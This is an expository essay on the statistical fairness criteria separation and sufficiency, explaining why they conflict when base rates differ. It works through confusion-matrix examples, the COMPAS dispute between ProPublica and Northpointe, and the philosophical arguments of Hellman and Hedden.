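# Separation and sufficiency as fairness criteria: why they conflict, and the Thorndikian family between them

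## The confusion matrix and the two criteria

Separation and sufficiency are two statistical criteria for judging whether a rule for making decisions about people, such as approving loans, admitting students or marking defendants as high risk, treats groups fairly. Both concern how the rule's mistakes fall across groups, most often races or sexes. A rule satisfies separation when people with the same actual outcome are equally likely to be misclassified in every group. It satisfies sufficiency when people who receive the same decision are equally likely to have the outcome in every group. If the outcome is more common in one group than in another, a rule that makes mistakes can almost never satisfy both. As one response, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) proposes a family of criteria between the two, named after the psychologist Robert Thorndike. All of these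 criteria can be calculated from four counts for each group: true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

### The four counts

Take 1,000 loan applicants, and label them Group 1. Suppose that 500 of them would repay and 500 would not, and that the lender approves 550. Comparing each decision with the true outcome gives the confusion matrix:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
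|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
| Would not repay | 150 false positives (FP) | 350 true negatives (TN) | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The second word of each name shows the decision, and the first shows whether it was right. So the 100 false negatives are people the lender refused who would have repaid. Six rates follow from the four counts.

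| Rate | Formula | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / everyone | 500/1,000 = 0.50 |
| Selection rate (q) | (TP + FP) / everyone | 550/1,000 = 0.55 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 400/500 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 150/500 = 0.30 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 400/550 ≈ 0.73 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 350/450 ≈ 0.78 |

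TPR and FPR are calculated along the rows of the matrix. Each is the share of people with the same outcome whom the lender approved. PPV and NPV are calculated down the columns, and each is the share of people with the same decision for whom it was correct. In their textbook chapter *Classification* (2023), Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the second pair as the result of swapping event and condition in the first. The false negative rate is 1 − TPR, here 0.20.

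The two directions are easy to confuse because both fractions have the same numerator, the 150 false positives. These are 30% of the people who would not repay and 27% of the people the lender approved. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry gives the false positive rate as the share of wrong predictions among everyone *predicted* to have the trait, which is 1 − PPV. On real data, as shown below, this mistake can reverse which group appears worse off.

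### Separation and sufficiency

Each person belongs to a group A, has a true outcome Y and receives a decision D. Separation requires D and A to be independent given Y, written D ⊥ A | Y. This means that among people with the same outcome, knowing the group does not help predict the decision. Sufficiency swaps D and Y, requiring Y ⊥ A | D, so among people who received the same decision, knowing the group does not help predict the outcome.

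With a yes-or-no outcome and a yes-or-no decision, each condition becomes a pair of equalities. Separation, which much of the machine learning literature calls equalized odds, means equal TPR and equal FPR across groups. Sufficiency means equal PPV and equal NPV. If the lender also serves a Group 2, separation requires it to approve 80% of the people there who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Sufficiency requires that about 73% of the people it approves there repay and that about 78% of those it refuses would have defaulted.

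Separation concerns how people are treated given their true outcome Y. An applicant who would have repaid a loan is asking about separation when she wonders whether her group hurt her chances. Sufficiency concerns people's likely outcomes given how they were treated, which is what a loan officer wants to know about a pile of approved files. At the time of the decision, the sufficiency question is the only one of the two that anyone can act on for a particular person, because nobody yet knows Y.

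Each criterion also has a commonly used weaker form. Equal opportunity requires only the equal TPR of separation, and predictive parity only the equal PPV of sufficiency. Unlike the full criteria, these weaker forms depend on which outcome is labelled positive. Relabelling swaps TPR with the true negative rate and PPV with NPV, but separation constrains both rates in the first pair and sufficiency both in the second. In lending, the positive outcome is the good one, repayment. In criminal risk assessment it is usually a new arrest, so equal TPR protects people who go on to reoffend and equal FPR protects those who do not. *Classification* calls this inversion a frequent source of confusion. The inversion probably explains why some 2026 lecture notes from the University of Toronto use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates.

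After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, psychologists who worked on school and employment tests began to define test fairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace equal TPR to Nancy Cole in 1973 and equal PPV to Robert Linn in the same year, though Linn defined it without recommending it. In 1976, Petersen and Novick considered both paired versions: equal TPR with equal TNR, and equal PPV with equal NPV. This work then largely stopped, and computer scientists arrived at the same formulas some forty years later.

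### Scores and decisions

Most rules first produce a score R, and somebody then picks a threshold and says yes to scores above it. Both criteria also apply to the score, with R in place of D.

For scores, the usual form of sufficiency is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group turn out positive. A calibrated score satisfies sufficiency, and a score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated by relabeling its values. But turning a calibrated score into a yes/no decision with a threshold can produce a decision that violates sufficiency, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose a calibrated score takes the values 0.6 and 0.9 above the threshold. If 100 people in one group clear it, 20 with a score of 0.6 and 80 with 0.9, then 84 turn out positive. In a second group with the proportions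 reversed, 66 do.

The ROC curve plots the (FPR, TPR) pairs that a score produces as its threshold moves from strict to lenient. A yes-or-no rule gives each group a single point, which is (0.30, 0.80) for group 1, and the rule satisfies separation exactly when every group has the same point.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the method. The reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them to later criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and the like. They treated scores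 of 5 to 10, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as "higher risk". The full sample had 7,214 people. For the two largest racial groups, the published counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
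| Base rate | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| Selection rate | 0.588 | 0.348 |
| TPR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| FPR | 0.448 | 0.235 |
| PPV | 0.630 | 0.591 |
| NPV | 0.650 | 0.712 |

ProPublica's charge against COMPAS rests on the error rates. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (45%) had the higher-risk label, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). The opposite error was more common among white defendants: 48% of those who were rearrested had a low-risk label, compared with 28% of rearrested Black defendants. COMPAS therefore fails separation, with a gap of about twenty points in each error rate.

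Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias, mainly on the grounds of predictive parity. Of the 2,174 Black defendants labeled higher risk, 1,369 (63%) were rearrested, as were 505 (59%) of the 854 white defendants with that label. A judge who sees the label therefore learns nearly the same thing about a defendant of either race.

These numbers do not quite satisfy sufficiency. The gap in PPV is about two standard errors, so chance is a borderline explanation, but the gap in NPV is six points and nearly four standard errors, which is too large to put down to chance. Chouldechova judged the score approximately calibrated and found that it meets predictive parity at this cut-off and the stricter ones. That seems a fair description, though predictive parity concerns only PPV, and sufficiency also requires equal NPV. Under either label, Black defendants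 were rearrested somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label, so the departure from sufficiency is, if anything, in their favour, while the departure from separation is heavily against them. Someone who computed the "false positive rate" by the encyclopedia's formula would get 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white ones, and would conclude that ProPublica had the disparity backwards.

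ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also addresses the company's objections to its method. Northpointe said that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positives. ProPublica answered this well by counting only scores of 8 to 10, which lowered the false positive rates to 16% and 5% and raised the ratio between the groups from about two to about three. Northpointe also said that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. ProPublica replied with a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for later recidivism, prior crimes, age and gender. But a comparison that holds recidivism fixed tests separation, and Northpointe's objection was based on sufficiency, so the reply could hardly have settled the dispute.

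One part of that reply is wrong. ProPublica cited likelihood ratios (TPR divided by FPR) of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own counts show that 59% of white defendants with higher scores were rearrested, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. A likelihood ratio measures how much the label should change the odds of rearrest, and in this sample those odds were already higher for Black defendants.

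ProPublica's COMPAS data have a flaw that neither side noticed at the time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. This wrongly kept 998 recidivists in the sample, which inflated the number of recidivists by about 40%. Without them, the overall base rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates do not change, since they involve only people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change, but PPV and NPV shift noticeably. In Group 1, for example, removing a fifth of the 500 positives at random leaves about 320 true positives and 80 false negatives, with the false positives unchanged. TPR is still 0.80, but PPV drops from 0.73 to 0.68. The correction therefore has little effect on ProPublica's argument, but the predictive values on Northpointe's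 side need recomputing.

A harder problem is that Y here is an arrest, which is not the same as an offence. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the difference affects every rate in the table. The separation question is meant to start from what a person is really like, but here it starts from a police record.

Perfect records would not have settled the dispute. Chouldechova showed that when base rates are as far apart as 51% and 39%, any cut-off that gives COMPAS equal PPV for both groups must leave their false positive rates or their false negative rates unequal.

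## Why separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ

Chouldechova's result takes only a few lines of algebra on the four counts. PPV is TP/(TP + FP), so for each true positive a rule produces (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. In Group 1 the lender approves 150/400 = 0.375 defaulters for every repayer it approves. For any group, then:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

A group of n people contains pn actual positives and (1 − p)n actual negatives, so TP equals TPR × pn and FP equals FPR × (1 − p)n. Substituting these and dividing both sides by (1 − p)n gives Chouldechova's identity:

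FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For Group 1 the right-hand side is 1 × 0.375 × 0.80 = 0.30, which matches the FPR in its confusion matrix.

The identity follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for a judge's intuitive predictions as well as an algorithm's, provided there is at least one true positive. Suppose a rule has the same PPV and the same TPR in two groups. The last two factors are then equal across the groups, so each group's false positive rate is proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is an actual positive. If the base rates differ and the rule makes any false positives, the false positive rates must differ too.

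Solving for PPV gives the same fact in a form that may be easier to remember:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

By Bayes' rule, the odds of repayment among a group's approved applicants equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR. Separation makes this ratio the same in every group, so if two groups have different overall odds, their odds among approved applicants also differ, which violates sufficiency.

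In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the odds of rearrest were 1,901 to 1,795 (1.06) for Black defendants and 966 to 1,488 (0.65) for white defendants. Suppose COMPAS had given white defendants the same PPV (0.63) and TPR (0.72) as Black defendants. By the identity, white defendants' FPR would have been 0.65 × 0.59 × 0.72 ≈ 0.27, compared with 0.45 for Black defendants. So even if COMPAS had satisfied both predictive parity and equal opportunity, the difference in base rates would have left a gap of 17 points in false positive rates, versus an actual gap of 21.

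### Two ways to treat Group 2

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in Group 2 would repay, a base rate of 0.3. The lender can satisfy separation by giving Group 2 the same error rates as Group 1, or sufficiency by giving it the same predictive values.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, same error rates | Group 2, same predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 400 | 240 | 112 |
| FN | 100 | 60 | 188 |
| FP | 150 | 210 | 42 |
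| TN | 350 | 490 | 658 |
| Selection rate | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.154 |
| TPR | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.373 |
| FPR | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.060 |
| PPV | 0.727 | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| NPV | 0.778 | 0.891 | 0.778 |

With the same error rates, 210 of the 450 people the lender approves in Group 2 default, or 47%, compared with 27% in Group 1. A loan officer who noticed this would have a reason to trust approvals less for Group 2 applicants.

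The predictive values need a little more work. If the lender approves a share q of Group 2, then 72.7% of that share and 22.2% of the rest must be repayers, and together they must make up the 30% of the group who would repay:

0.727q + 0.222(1 − q) = 0.30

The only solution is q = 0.154. The lender approves 154 people in Group 2, and 42 of them (27%) default, the same rate as in Group 1. But it approves only 37% of the people in Group 2 who would have repaid, compared with 80% in Group 1.

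The equation for q has a solution only if the group's base rate lies between 1 − NPV and PPV, here between 0.222 and 0.727. If the base rate were 0.2, no rule could match Group 1's predictive values.

Second, sufficiency determines which group has the higher error rate of each kind. When PPV and NPV are fixed, q, TPR and FPR all rise with p. An informative but imperfect rule that satisfies sufficiency therefore always has a higher TPR and FPR in the group with the higher base rate. In lending, this favours that group. In criminal risk assessment, where a positive decision is unfavourable, the group with the higher rearrest rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, which is the pattern ProPublica found. The pattern alone is therefore weak evidence that a tool treats race improperly, though the people wrongly labelled higher risk are harmed either way.

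### The theorem for scores

COMPAS produces a score before anyone applies a cut-off, and the conflict exists there too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores between 0 and 1 and asked for three things:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that actual positives have the same average score in both groups;
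- balance for the negative class, which is the same condition for actual negatives.

The two balance conditions are weaker than separation because they equalize only the average scores, not the whole distributions. For a score that takes only the values 0 and 1, the average among negatives is the FPR.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available features allow perfect prediction. It assumes that the score's designer already knows, for every combination of features, exactly what share of people with those features turn out positive. Better estimates or more data on the same features would therefore not remove the conflict. The theorem also covers scores that a human assigns.

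The original proof handles people sorted into bins, possibly at random. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a much shorter one that uses only averages. Write m₁ for the average score of actual positives and m₀ for that of actual negatives. The balance conditions make m₁ and m₀ the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate. But a group's average score is also a weighted average of m₁ and m₀, so

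p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 this gives two equations:

0.5 = 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₀

0.3 = 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 0.2 = 0.2(m₁ − m₀), so m₁ − m₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so m₁ must be 1 and m₀ must be 0, meaning every actual positive has a score of 1 and every actual negative a score of 0. The same steps give this result for any two different base rates. If the base rates are equal, the subtraction gives 0 = 0, which does not constrain the score.

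This proof uses calibration only to show that each group's average score equals its base rate. The theorem therefore still holds if base rate tracking replaces calibration, which lets the average score differ from the base rate as long as the difference is the same in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

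### Long lists of criteria

Smola and Smola prove, as their main result, that an auditor who gives up on satisfying every criterion cannot guarantee that a rule is fair by testing it against a finite list of checks, however long.

In this framework, a criterion compares the average of some quantity in two groups, such as income or whether the rule selects a person. Two groups can have the same average income but different spreads, which a comparison of averages would miss. The general proof is geometric and represents the whole difference between the two groups' feature distributions as an arrow, and each criterion as a direction. A criterion holds if its direction is at right angles to the arrow. If the groups differ at all, the arrow has some length, so the criterion that points along the arrow fails, however many others hold.

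This is true even when base rates are equal, and it is less alarming than it sounds. The criterion that fails may concern a difference that nobody has reason to care about, and Smola and Smola say that whether a difference matters depends on the application. For a yes-or-no decision, separation and sufficiency also require only two equalities each, and an auditor can check all four. The result is more troublesome for scores that take infinitely many values, because equal error rates at any finite number of thresholds do not rule out unequal rates at another, so certifying separation requires infinitely many equalities. If such a score satisfies both separation and sufficiency and base rates differ, it must predict perfectly, which is Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

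Smola and Smola also give a bound for finite lists of checks. If a calibrated score passes the best-chosen m checks of separation, the average distance between score and outcome is at most 1/(√(m + 1) × the gap in base rates). The gap between Group 1 and Group 2 is 0.2, so the bound is 5/√(m + 1). The average distance for a calibrated score never exceeds 0.5, so the bound adds no information until the list has about a hundred checks.

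Real data can require fewer criteria than the worst case. In the COMPAS data, two well-chosen criteria accounted for about 90% of the measured difference in features between Black and white defendants. Reaching the same share in income data from California took 30 criteria.

### When both criteria can hold

Kleinberg and colleagues name two exceptions to the conflict, equal base rates and perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, separation and sufficiency are nearly equivalent for yes-or-no decisions. If two groups have the same base rate p, TPR and FPR, their confusion matrices have the same proportions, so their PPV and NPV are also equal. Conversely, if they have the same p, PPV and NPV, their TPR and FPR are equal unless the decision carries no information about the outcome.

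Equal base rates make it possible for a score to satisfy both separation and sufficiency, but don't guarantee it. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups turn out positive. Everyone in the first group scores 0.5, while in the second group half score 0.1 and half score 0.9. Both scores can be calibrated, but actual positives average 0.5 in the first group and 0.82 in the second, so separation fails. The simplest score that meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions gives everyone the base rate, which they admit is not very informative.

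The base rates come from the recorded outcome, so if police records overstate the difference in offending between two groups, they also overstate the conflict between separation and sufficiency.

Perfect prediction satisfies both criteria because the decision always equals the outcome. A yes-or-no rule that is wrong about everybody also satisfies both, since reversing its decisions would make it perfect. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) exempts only the rule that always matches the outcome in its account of the theorem for yes-or-no decisions. That is correct for calibration, which the paper uses there, but the rule that is always wrong also satisfies sufficiency.

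For outcomes and predictions with any number of values, Baer and colleagues reproduce an argument by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. It assumes that every combination of group, outcome and prediction has a positive probability. An argument about the make-up of the approved applicants shows why an assumption like this is necessary. Under separation, once you know that someone would repay, learning that the lender approved them reveals nothing more about their group. The approved repayers must therefore contain the same share of Group 2 as all repayers do. Under sufficiency, once you know that the lender approved someone, learning that they would repay reveals nothing more about their group, so the approved repayers must also contain the same share of Group 2 as all approved applicants do. The same goes for defaulters. If the lender approves some of each, then:

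share of Group 2 among repayers = share among the approved = share among defaulters

But Group 2 makes up 37.5% of repayers (300 of 800) and 58% of defaulters (700 of 1,200), so its share of approved applicants cannot equal both.

The argument fails only if no decision goes to both repayers and defaulters. With two possible outcomes, that makes the decision a perfect guide to the outcome. A single empty cell in the confusion matrix is not enough, although it does rescue three of the four rates. Suppose the lender approves 40% of repayers in each group and no defaulters:

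| | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | FPR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 200 | 300 | 0 | 500 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Group 2 | 120 | 180 | 0 | 700 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.795 |

TPR, FPR and PPV are all equal across the two groups, so separation and predictive parity both hold, even though the rule misses most repayers. Smola and Smola show that this case and the one with no true positives are the only exceptions to Chouldechova's result when base rates differ. Sufficiency still fails, because 37.5% of the people refused in Group 1 would have repaid, compared with 20% in Group 2. A rule with no false negatives instead has equal NPV and unequal PPV.

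When the outcome has more than two values, separation and sufficiency can both hold even though base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Benger and Ligett constructed such a case in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. The outcome can be described as the ordered results of three coin tosses, which have eight possible values. In one group each coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so all eight sequences have probability 1/8. In the other group the probability of heads is 1/4, so the sequence with no heads has probability 27/64, each sequence with one head 9/64, each with two heads 3/64, and the one with three heads 1/64. The prediction is the number of heads.

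Separation holds because the sequence determines the number of heads, whatever the group. Sufficiency holds because, given the number of heads, each sequence has the same probability in both groups. If the prediction is two heads, for example, each of the three possible sequences has probability 1/3 in either group. But the prediction is imperfect, since it does not determine which of the three occurred.

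This exception is real but narrow. The groups differ only in the number of heads, which the prediction always gets right. The argument about shares shows that this is typical. Any two outcomes that can receive the same prediction must contain the groups in the same proportions, so a prediction that satisfies both criteria can be uncertain only about parts of the outcome that don't vary with group. To use this exception, a lender would have to predict without error whatever makes the groups' repayment rates differ.

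*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conflict extends to outcomes with more than two values, such as credit tiers or triage levels.

### Which halves can hold together

A rule can still satisfy one of separation's two equalities together with one of sufficiency's, which gives four possible pairs. The table shows, for each pair, what happens to Group 2 if it must match Group 1 on both rates.

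| Rates equal to Group 1's | TP | FN | FP | TN | What happens to the other two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and PPV | 240 | 60 | 90 | 610 | FPR 0.129 (Group 1: 0.30), NPV 0.910 (0.778) |
| FPR and NPV | 160 | 140 | 210 | 490 | TPR 0.533 (0.80), PPV 0.432 (0.727) |
| TPR and NPV | 240 | 60 | 490 | 210 | FPR 0.70 (0.30), PPV 0.329 (0.727) |
| FPR and PPV | – | – | – | – | Impossible: needs 560 true positives, but only 300 people would repay |

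In the first row, the lender satisfies both equal opportunity (equal TPR) and predictive parity (equal PPV), but only if it approves 80% of repayers in both groups while cutting the FPR from 0.30 in Group 1 to 0.129 in Group 2. If the score has the same ROC curve in both groups, no threshold can achieve this, because a TPR of 0.80 comes with an FPR of 0.30 in both. The lender needs a more accurate rule for the group with the lower base rate, and could perhaps get one by collecting better information about its members.

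A lender that cannot find one could still equalize the two rates by making the rule worse for Group 1. Suppose the best it can do in Group 2 is a TPR of 0.80 with an FPR of 0.30, which gives a PPV of 0.533. To get the same PPV in Group 1 while keeping the TPR at 0.80, it would have to approve 350 defaulters instead of 150. The two groups would then have equal TPRs and equal PPVs, but no applicant in Group 2 would be better off.

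The roles reverse in the second row, where the rule for Group 2 can be less accurate than the rule for Group 1. A lender that started from Group 2 would therefore need a more accurate rule for Group 1, which has the *higher* base rate.

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, worked out which of seven common criteria can hold together for yes-or-no decisions: equal selection rates (demographic parity), equal TPR, equal FPR, equal PPV, equal NPV, equal accuracy, and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives (treatment equality). They count a combination as possible if all the cells of both confusion matrices can still vary over some range, for a range of different base rates. All 21 pairs are possible, but only 5 of the 35 triples are, and no set of four is. Twelve combinations are maximal, meaning that adding any of the remaining criteria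 makes them impossible.

Five of the twelve are triples. The right-hand column follows from the definitions of the rates.

| Triple | What it requires when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rate, TPR and FPR | TPR = FPR, so the decision carries no information |
| Equal TPR, FPR and accuracy | The rule errs as often on positives as on negatives |
| Equal TPR, PPV and FN/FP ratio | TP, FN and FP are all proportional to the base rate |
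| Equal FPR, NPV and FN/FP ratio | TN, FP and FN are all proportional to 1 − p |
| Equal PPV, NPV and accuracy | PPV = NPV |

The other seven are pairs. Four combine equal selection rates with one of equal PPV, equal NPV, equal accuracy or an equal FN/FP ratio. The other three are equal TPR with equal NPV, equal FPR with equal PPV, and equal accuracy with an equal FN/FP ratio.

None of the twelve combines all of separation with either half of sufficiency, or all of sufficiency with either half of separation. A designer can satisfy one criterion in full or half of each. The third triple is the first row of the Group 2 table. In that row, TP, FN and FP are each 0.6 times their Group 1 values, matching the ratio of the base rates (0.3 to 0.5), and true negatives make up the rest of the group. The equal FN/FP ratio therefore follows from equal TPR and equal PPV.

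Defrance and De Bie solved the last triple numerically because its equation looked opaque, but the condition behind it is simple. Accuracy is the average of PPV and NPV, weighted by the shares of people selected and refused. Under sufficiency, groups with different base rates must have different selection rates, so their accuracies can be equal only if PPV equals NPV.

Their test for "possible" is loose. The first triple passes even though, as they point out, only an essentially random classifier can satisfy it. Equal FPR with equal PPV also passes, but Group 2 cannot achieve it at Group 1's rates. To equalize both measures, the lender would have to approve at most 43% of the repayers in Group 1.

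Defrance and De Bie consider that same pair, equal FPR and equal PPV, the natural choice for COMPAS, because both criteria concern false positives and a wrongful high-risk label is the worst result for a defendant. But they find that it forces a large difference in accuracy between the groups, because with ProPublica's counts the TPR for white defendants would have to be 1.63 times the TPR for Black defendants. No TPR can exceed 1, so the tool could flag at most 61% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, even if it flagged every white defendant who was.

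## The case for each criterion

A compromise between separation and sufficiency makes sense only if both criteria protect something. The best-known defence of separation concerns error rates, and the best-known defence of sufficiency concerns calibration, but each supports a narrower condition than the criterion as defined above.

### Error rates and treatment

The simplest argument for equal TPR, which Nancy Cole gave in 1973, is that people who would succeed if selected deserve the same chance of selection whatever their group. Deborah Hellman (2020), a legal scholar, makes a more general case for looking at error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. It has four steps:

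1. Equal predictive values mean that a prediction carries the same information about members of each group, so they bear on what to believe about a person.
2. The right action depends on what one believes and also on how bad each kind of mistake would be.
3. Fairness between groups is mainly about how people act towards them.
4. Equal predictive values are therefore a poor measure of fairness, and the balance between the two kinds of error is a better one.

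Two examples show that the right action depends on more than how likely something is. A mother finds a live bat in the house where she lives with her baby. The pediatrician thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful finding of liability.

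These examples show that costs matter, but they don't directly support separation, since TPR and FPR don't include costs either. The juror also needs to know that the figure is 75% before using the costs to reach a verdict. Hellman accepts that accurate beliefs often matter for decisions.

On this account, unequal accuracy matters to fairness mainly through the direction of the errors. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge better than men's. If it gives men better grades than they deserve, men as a group have little to complain about. A well-prepared man might object that he looks no better than less-prepared men with the same grade. But if nobody reading the grades knows who is a man, a well-prepared woman has the same problem, so both complaints are about a bad exam, not about sex. This argument depends heavily on the grades being anonymous, because an employer who knows that a candidate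 is a man and that men's grades are less reliable may discount his.

Hellman proposes that the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate should be the same in each group. Separation guarantees this, but the ratios can also match when the rates differ between groups. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the ratio is 1.60 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants.

A ratio is useful because it seems to reveal how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, while airport security accepts many pointless searches to avoid missing one terrorist. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict Black defendants, this would clearly be unequal treatment. Hellman points out that one could also describe this policy as two different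 error ratios.

But the ratio also depends on who is being judged. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met in the street, courts applying the usual standard of proof would produce a very different ratio than they do for people arrested on strong evidence. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness that should be investigated, not as unfair in themselves.

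The investigation could find that the data are wrong, or that they are accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If bad schools led more Black students to drop out, and dropping out predicts rearrest, a score that uses education makes their past mistreatment a reason to treat them worse now. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that only calibration within groups could be a necessary condition of fairness. He describes a prediction rule that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it violates, because any criterion that a perfectly fair rule can violate is not necessary.

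Everyone in a population receives, at random, a biased coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes, again at random, to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The rule uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

Hedden gives three reasons to call this rule perfectly fair. It ignores which room a person is in. The label is clearly the right information to use and isn't a stand-in for the room. No other rule could be expected to predict as well.

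Now suppose each kind of coin lands heads exactly as often as its label indicates. In room A, for example, 9 of the 12 coins labelled 0.75 land heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| TP, FP, FN, TN | 9, 3, 1, 7 | 6, 4, 4, 6 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.60 |
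| NPV | 0.875 | 0.60 |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Rooms A and B have the same base rate, but every other rate differs between them. Separation therefore fails, and the cause cannot be a difference in base rates, which is what drives the impossibility theorems. Thorndike's rule, which equalizes the ratio of selection rate to base rate, also fails because that ratio is 1.2 in room A and 1.0 in room B. In total, ten of the eleven criteria fail.

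Calibration holds in Hedden's coin example because each score is the coin's real chance of landing heads, whichever room it is in. Hedden also argues that calibration should be required because, without it, the same score would be evidence of a different probability in each group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He concedes in a footnote that this reason supports only sufficiency for scores, the weaker condition that people with the same score turn out positive equally often in each group, even if that rate differs from the score.

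Sufficiency for yes-or-no decisions, however, fails in the coin case, because PPV and NPV both differ between groups. So this argument supports sufficiency only for the score, and does not support Northpointe's defence of COMPAS by predictive parity.

### Replies to the coin argument

One could object that the coin predictions have no consequences and so cannot be unfair. Hedden replies that even if payoffs depended on the predictions, no one would be worse off because of their room.

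A more serious objection is that people are unlike coins. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, distinguish predictions that use data about one individual, like the label on a coin, from predictions that use data about how similar people behaved. They conclude that the usual group criteria may still matter in most applications, because most predictions about loans or crime are of the second kind. The distinction is real, but I think Hedden can partly answer the objection.

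The paper repeats the argument with any calibrated score for default or reoffending, again assigning people to rooms at random. Error rates can still differ between the rooms, though nobody suffers because of their room.

Both versions use groups with no social meaning. Hedden grants that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and no influence on how people behave, but answers that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary. That is right if the criterion has to hold between every possible pair of groups, but it leaves open whether equal error rates could be necessary between groups with a particular history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone take roughly this view, holding that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening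 predictions for others.

Other critics attack calibration itself. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that in ordinary hiring we do not treat a lack of calibration as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Hu, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that among borrowers with a score of 0.7, 70% of men and 70% of women repay their loans, but 90% of homeowners and only 50% of renters do. The score is calibrated by sex, but it means different things for an owner and a renter. Only perfect prediction would be calibrated for every possible group. This weakens the claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone, though someone who cares mainly about race and sex can still ask for calibration on those.

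### Why accurate scores give unequal error rates

The coin rule made more mistakes in room B because the people there had coins with probabilities close to 0.5, whose flips are hard to predict. Economists and statisticians call the general problem infra-marginality. A decision standard applies at the margin, to the weakest applicant the lender will still approve, but error rates average over everyone, including people far from the margin.

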